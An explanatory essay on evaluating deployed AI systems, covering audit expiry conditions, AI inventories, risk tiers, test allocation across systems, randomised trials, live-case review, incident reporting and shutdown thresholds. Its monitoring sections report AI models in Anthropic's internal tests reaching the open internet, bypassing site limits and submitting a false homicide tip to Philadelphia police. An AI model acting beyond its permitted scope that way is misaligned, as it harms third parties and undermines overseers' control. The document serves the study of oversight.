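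This suggests that a test can become much more useful once someone has compared its past scores with live results. But the Meta study predicted only engagement, and people may keep using an assistant that gives them wrong answers. In reply to the objection that companies already measure live use, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly argues that clicks and return visits show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check its answers or who has to correct its mistakes.

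A test result is most likely to carry over when the organisation runs the version the evaluator tested, its real work resembles the test tasks, and the configuration stays the same. Epic's figures for version 2 held up at hospitals that had tuned the model to their own patients, but simulated muting removed most of the model's value in Boston. These conditions are matters of degree. A small change in the mix of letters will probably do little harm, but a single new permission can allow a previously harmless mistake to trigger a payment.

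The housing office can copy OpenAI's method on a small scale. Before it accepts version 4.3, it can run last month's letters through the new version and have staff check a sample of the results. The test should use the real instructions, filters and ticket software, because differences in the setup around the model caused OpenAI's largest errors. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks in testing and in live use, so that staff can investigate when the results differ. The office still needs to monitor the system in use, because tenants may send new kinds of requests that last month's letters didn't include.

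### Validity conditions and expiry dates

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically. This requires each finding to include a definition of "material change", a change large enough to require a new review. For the insurer's claims tool, the conditions might look like this.

| Condition at the time of the audit | What ends the finding |
|---|---|
| The tool uses one named version of the base model | The supplier replaces or retrains the model |
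| A person approves every payment above $500 | Anyone raises the limit |
| All claims concern car repairs | The insurer adds another kind of claim |
| All documents come from verified garages | Another system starts to supply documents |
| The audit is less than a year old | The year ends |

The finding would have lapsed when the manager raised the approval limit after the storm, and again when the insurer connected the tool to its chat service. An auditor could have written the conditions under which the finding held without anticipating either change, because they only describe the system as it was when audited.

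The expiry date is there for changes that nobody notices. Customers may gradually start to make different kinds of claims, or a supplier may update a model without telling anyone. No date is exactly right, but a company's habits usually change more slowly than its software. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing technical decisions after events such as a new release or serious incident, and checking settings and behaviour automatically and continuously. They warn that findings from their lowest assurance level have a "short half-life".

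Other industries already work in a similar way. Organisations with an information security certificate must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

Deciding when an audit no longer applies is especially hard for AI products, because they change so often and experts haven't agreed on which changes are material. If every update invalidated the findings, a six-week audit of a product that changes monthly would be out of date before the auditor published it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes, but caution auditors against overreacting to them. One compromise would be to rerun a small fixed test after each minor update and repeat the full audit only if the results shift. Giving the product new permissions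 should probably trigger a review whatever the test results, because an accuracy test won't detect that change.

A company that decides for itself which changes are material has a reason to call them minor, just as New York's employers had a reason to decide that the bias audit law didn't cover their software. The auditor should therefore list which kinds of change count as material before the company wants to make any of them.

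When a finding lapses, the audit no longer supports the claim that the system is safe, though the system may still be safe. The insurer could keep using its claims tool but restore the $500 approval limit until the auditor has reviewed the change.

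## Dividing tests, audits and monitoring across a portfolio

The insurer can write detailed validity conditions for its claims tool because it oversees only three systems. The city has 200, so it has to decide which get an outside audit, which get a few hundred tests, and which get only an occasional check of their results.

### Building the inventory

The city first needs a list of its AI systems, like those that banks and federal agencies keep. Each entry should record:

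- what the system does, who is responsible for it, and how many times a month people use it
- the base model, its version and its supplier
- the configuration, especially anything the system can do without a person's approval
- other systems that send it data or act on its output
- the latest test or audit, and the conditions under which the result holds

With the base models recorded, the city can find every affected system when a supplier announces a change or a fault.

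The inventory should also include shared testing tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases, so a list of that partner's other tests would have shown where to look next.

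The first way an inventory fails is by missing systems, which are then left out of every later step. A department may pay for a chatbot out of its own small budget, or a supplier may add an AI feature to software the city has used for years.

A city can estimate how many AI systems are missing from its records by comparing two lists that different people compiled. Suppose 160 systems appear in invoices, 150 appear in network records, and 120 appear in both. The network records include 120 of the 160 systems in the invoices, or 75%. If they also include 75% of all the city's systems, the total is 200. The two lists together include 190, so about 10 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because a free app on an employee's phone may not appear on either list.

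Listing a system doesn't ensure that anyone evaluates it. Ho and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, including facial recognition and traveller screening. The department's 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The latest plans of seven other federal departments and agencies also don't mention evaluating AI.

### Sorting systems by possible harm

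The city next sorts its systems by how much harm a failure could cause. Ho and colleagues propose three increasingly demanding levels of evaluation, illustrated here with the city's own examples.

| Possible harm | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Performance measurement: a few regular figures on whether the system does its job | Meeting summariser |
| Medium | Quality assurance: continuing checks of live results against a set standard | Letter sorter |
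| High | A pilot or randomised trial before full use | Housing-benefit checker |

Outside audits are too expensive for most systems on the list, so the city should reserve them for the highest tier and for base models that many of its systems share.

Someone outside the department should approve each system's tier, because managers have a reason to put their own systems in a low one. A system can also come to need a higher tier, as the letter sorter would if staff began using it to rank tenants for emergency housing.

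Performance measurement has long had its own problems. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them, and critics found that agencies learned to choose goals they could easily meet. Ho and colleagues also criticise agencies for setting each measure in isolation. For example, the Social Security Administration aims to cut the processing time for disability claims to 215 days, partly through automation. Its plan separately tracks overpayments and underpayments but hardly covers the accuracy of the automated tools, so a faulty tool that speeds up claims could look like a success.

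### NIST's draft framework

The city has to design its own assessment for a system in the highest tier. It can use the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), which NIST published as a draft in August 2026. Under this framework, an organisation assembles "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the housing-benefit checker, they might go like this:

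1. **Articulate and organise.** The city decides what it needs to know, such as how often the checker turns down tenants who qualify.
2. **Define and construct.** Staff choose the measurements and prepare the tests, perhaps 500 old applications with known outcomes and a two-month trial in one office.
3. **Apply and measure.** Staff run the tests and the trial.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The city works out what the results support and what it still doesn't know.

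NIST sets no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, a consultant on technology risk, NIST's draft framework warns that a system optimised for a benchmark may still do badly in real use, and it recommends combining several methods, including tests under real conditions. Marks expects companies to feel pressure to turn the framework into another checklist, and suggests that managers ask what an evaluation was for, why staff chose its measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what nobody tested.

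Designing 200 such assessments would use up the city's budget, so the city will have to use a common one-page test report for most of the lower tiers. The draft is also too new to have a track record, as NIST took comments on it until October 6.

### Dividing 10,000 tests

Suppose an insurer can afford 10,000 tests across three systems. System A is a customer chatbot, system B reads claims documents, and system C pays large claims. The insurer wants the most precise estimate it can get of its total monthly loss from failures. If every test costs the same, it should divide the tests in proportion to

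uses × cost per failure × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the failure rate. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With n tests, a system adds (uses × cost per failure)² × p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimated loss. The total variance is lowest when one more test would reduce it by the same amount for every system, and that happens when the tests follow the rule.

| System | Uses a month | Cost per failure | Failure rate | Weight under the rule | Tests |
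|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | $1 | 2% | 140,000 | 550 |
| B | 50,000 | $200 | 1% | 994,987 | 3,909 |
| C | 2,000 | $10,000 | 0.5% | 1,410,674 | 5,541 |

System A accounts for 95% of the uses but gets under 6% of the tests. The expected loss from all three systems is $220,000 a month, and with this division the standard error of the estimate is about $25,000. An equal division would give a standard error of about $30,000, which is not much worse. Dividing the tests in proportion to use would give about $327,000, more than the expected loss, because system C would get only 19 tests.

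System C's share is 5,541 tests, but it makes only 2,000 payments a month, so staff would do better to review every live payment. A full review leaves no sampling error for that month, and it can also prevent losses if staff do it before the money goes out. System C's failures cost about $100,000 a month, so a review that catches nearly all of them pays for itself if it costs less than about $50 a payment. If a review costs the same as a test, the insurer has 8,000 tests left and should give 987 to system A and 7,013 to system B.

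The rule requires a first guess at the failure rate that the tests are supposed to measure. The insurer can take one from a similar system or from a small first round of tests. A rough guess is usually good enough, because the rule uses a square root. If system C really fails 2% of the time, four times the guess, its weight is still about half what it should be. But a guess of zero would give the system no tests, so for a system that has passed 300 tests without a failure, the insurer should enter the upper bound of 1%.

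An error in the cost per failure has a larger effect, since doubling that cost doubles the weight. If tests differ in price, the insurer should divide each weight by the square root of the price per test, so a system whose tests cost four times as much gets half as many. The city would also need a minimum for small systems. It could set aside 2,000 of 10,000 tests to give each of its 200 systems at least ten. Ten tests can show that a system is badly broken, though they won't reveal a 1% failure rate.

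The rule is for estimating an average loss and doesn't help estimate losses in the worst month, when systems that share a base model may fail together.

### Pilots and randomised trials

The city can't learn from a failure rate whether it is better off with a system than without it. It has to compare the two. Ho and colleagues list seven ways of evaluating AI, including benchmarks, audits and quality assurance, and count only pilots and randomised trials as able to show cause and effect. This is generous to pilots, since many have no control group. In a pilot, a few staff use the system on real work for a while. They will probably notice if it is slow or awkward, or if colleagues ignore its advice. But if results improve, the city can't tell without a control group whether they would have improved anyway. Ho and colleagues mention a leading law firm that tried an AI assistant for more than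 a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made lawyers more productive.

In a randomised trial, the city would send a random half of its benefit applications to staff who use the checker and the rest to staff who don't. Colorado's labour department learned from such a trial that a tool its staff liked saved no time.

Trials are poor at measuring rare failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong decisions from 1% to 0.5%, the city would need about 4,700 applications in each group. At 500 applications a month, filling both groups would take over a year and a half, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The city should use trials to measure things that vary from case to case, such as staff time, and rely on other methods for rare errors.

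Large technology companies already have the means to run such trials. Ho and colleagues point out that these companies seldom change even the colour of a button without an experiment, yet organisations often introduce high-stakes AI based on internal benchmarks and demonstrations.

### Triggers for retesting

The inventory should list the events that call for a new test of each system. These include changes to the model or its permissions, and growth in use, because a system with ten times as many uses has ten times the weight in the allocation rule. A serious failure in one system should prompt a check of others with the same base model or the same kind of permission.

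Triggers fail when nobody learns of the event, for example when a supplier updates a model without notice. The city can catch such changes by running a short fixed test every week on each base model it uses. Triggers can also overwhelm the staff. If 120 systems share a model and the supplier replaces it, all 120 are due for a retest on the same day. The city should decide the retest order in advance, starting with the highest tier, and keep the old version running for those systems if the supplier allows it.

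### Random review of live cases

Between tests, staff can check what the system did in a sample of real cases. The sample has to be random if the city or the insurer wants to estimate a failure rate from it. Complaints are a poor basis for that estimate because they come mainly from people who notice a mistake and have time to pursue it.

Suppose the insurer reviews 500 of system B's 50,000 cases each month. At a failure rate of 1%, it should find about five failures. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the failure rate triples, the insurer has about an 88% chance of noticing in the first month. If the rate only doubles, the chance is 42%, and noticing takes more than two months on average. Each month at the doubled rate costs an extra $100,000.

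Live review mostly misses rare failures. A failure that affects one use in 10,000 happens about five times a month in system B, and the sample has only a 5% chance of including any of those cases. Reviewers can also deliberately select risky cases, such as unusually large claims, but they should keep those results separate from the random sample. The review can't cover people who gave up before the system recorded a case.

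A fluent summary that leaves out the important sentence may satisfy a reviewer who reads only the summary, so reviewers should sometimes judge the original document before they see the system's answer. An organisation that relies on only one group of reviewers may also miss what another group would notice. Ho and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which both testers and expert annotators rated the risks of seven AI applications on a ten-point scale. For one application, people trying it out in the field gave an average of 5.0 and the experts 3.6. For another, testers who were trying to make it misbehave gave 2.2 and the experts 3.5.

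### Incident reports and the false police tip

Incident reports can reveal rare or unexpected failures that a sample would miss, but only after somebody notices the failure. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on random web pages and carried them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which had never reached an investigator, among the site's spam.

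Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms, so monitoring only for breaches of those instructions could have missed the tip. The spam filter also kept the tip from the people most likely to complain about it.

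This tip did little harm, but a delay that long could be expensive elsewhere. If system C's failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2% and nobody noticed for 81 days, the insurer would have about 80 extra failures, at a cost of $800,000. An incident record should give the dates of the failure, its discovery and the warning to those affected, so that managers can see whether the organisation is slow to notice problems or slow to report them.

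The number of incident reports can rise because a system got worse, because more people used it, or because staff became more willing to report, so it should not be treated as a failure rate. Reports from other organisations are still useful for deciding what to test. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, with entries such as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AI wrote that entry's summary, so anyone who relies on it should check the original reports.

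Many incidents probably never reach a public list. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), large companies in most countries have no confidential channel for reporting AI incidents, unless they are frontier developers or already have reporting duties in areas such as cybersecurity. The city may therefore never hear that another city's letter sorter lost a report of a gas leak.

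### Limiting or stopping a system

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the false tip and similar cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the restriction covers all of these evaluations and will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Tests that don't need the internet could continue. Applying the restriction to every model made sense because other tests could have had similar gaps in their instructions.

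An organisation can usually choose among several such limits. It can remove a permission, require a person's approval, restrict the system to simple cases, or switch it off. It should decide beforehand at what failure rate it will impose each one. Suppose staff could handle system C's payments by hand for an extra $80 each, or $160,000 a month. At $10,000 per failure, switching the system off saves money only if it prevents more than 16 failures a month, or 0.8% of payments. If staff make mistakes on 0.3% of payments, the insurer should switch the system off when its failure rate passes 1.1%.

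This step often fails for ordinary reasons. The only person with authority to stop the system may be on holiday, or the staff who used to do the work by hand may have left. If 120 systems depend on one faulty base model, the city may not have enough staff to take over the work of all of them at once. It could test its capacity by switching off one important system for a day each year and recording how staff cope.

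### What large organisations do

There is little evidence on how many organisations follow these steps. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied what large companies disclose about AI. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model searched the documents for mentions of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications.

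| Finding | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged none of the 24 risks | 32% | 62% (range 54–70%) |
| Acknowledged discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Acknowledged that AI may perform unreliably | 18% | 3.6% |
| Acknowledged risks from several AI systems interacting | 1% | 0.1% |

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging a risk. The companies mentioned the risks that experts considered most severe no more often than other risks.

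These figures cover only what companies disclose. A bank may test its systems thoroughly and publish nothing, while another company may publish principles that nobody follows. The researchers emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and only 16 replied. The sample also leaves out companies that weren't publicly listed, including OpenAI and, at the time, Anthropic. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Evidence about actual practice, such as the federal survey of how American hospitals check their predictive AI, is narrower in scope.

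No study appears to link AI inventories, risk tiers or live-case review to fewer failures. The closest evidence comes from other fields. Better audits in Gujarat led to less pollution, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. But pollution is easier to measure than AI failures, and a company's count of AI failures can fall simply because it misses more of them.

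Better monitoring can also make an organisation look worse. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and notices 20. It then introduces live-case review, which cuts failures to 80 a year, and notices 48 of them. Its recorded failures have more than doubled, although its actual failures have fallen by a fifth. Researchers comparing companies' own incident counts could easily conclude that monitoring does harm.

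The city could run a fairer comparison itself by randomly choosing 100 of its 200 systems for live-case review in the first year. One outside team would check a separate sample of cases from all 200, using the same definition of failure for both groups, so the extra monitoring wouldn't distort the count of failures.
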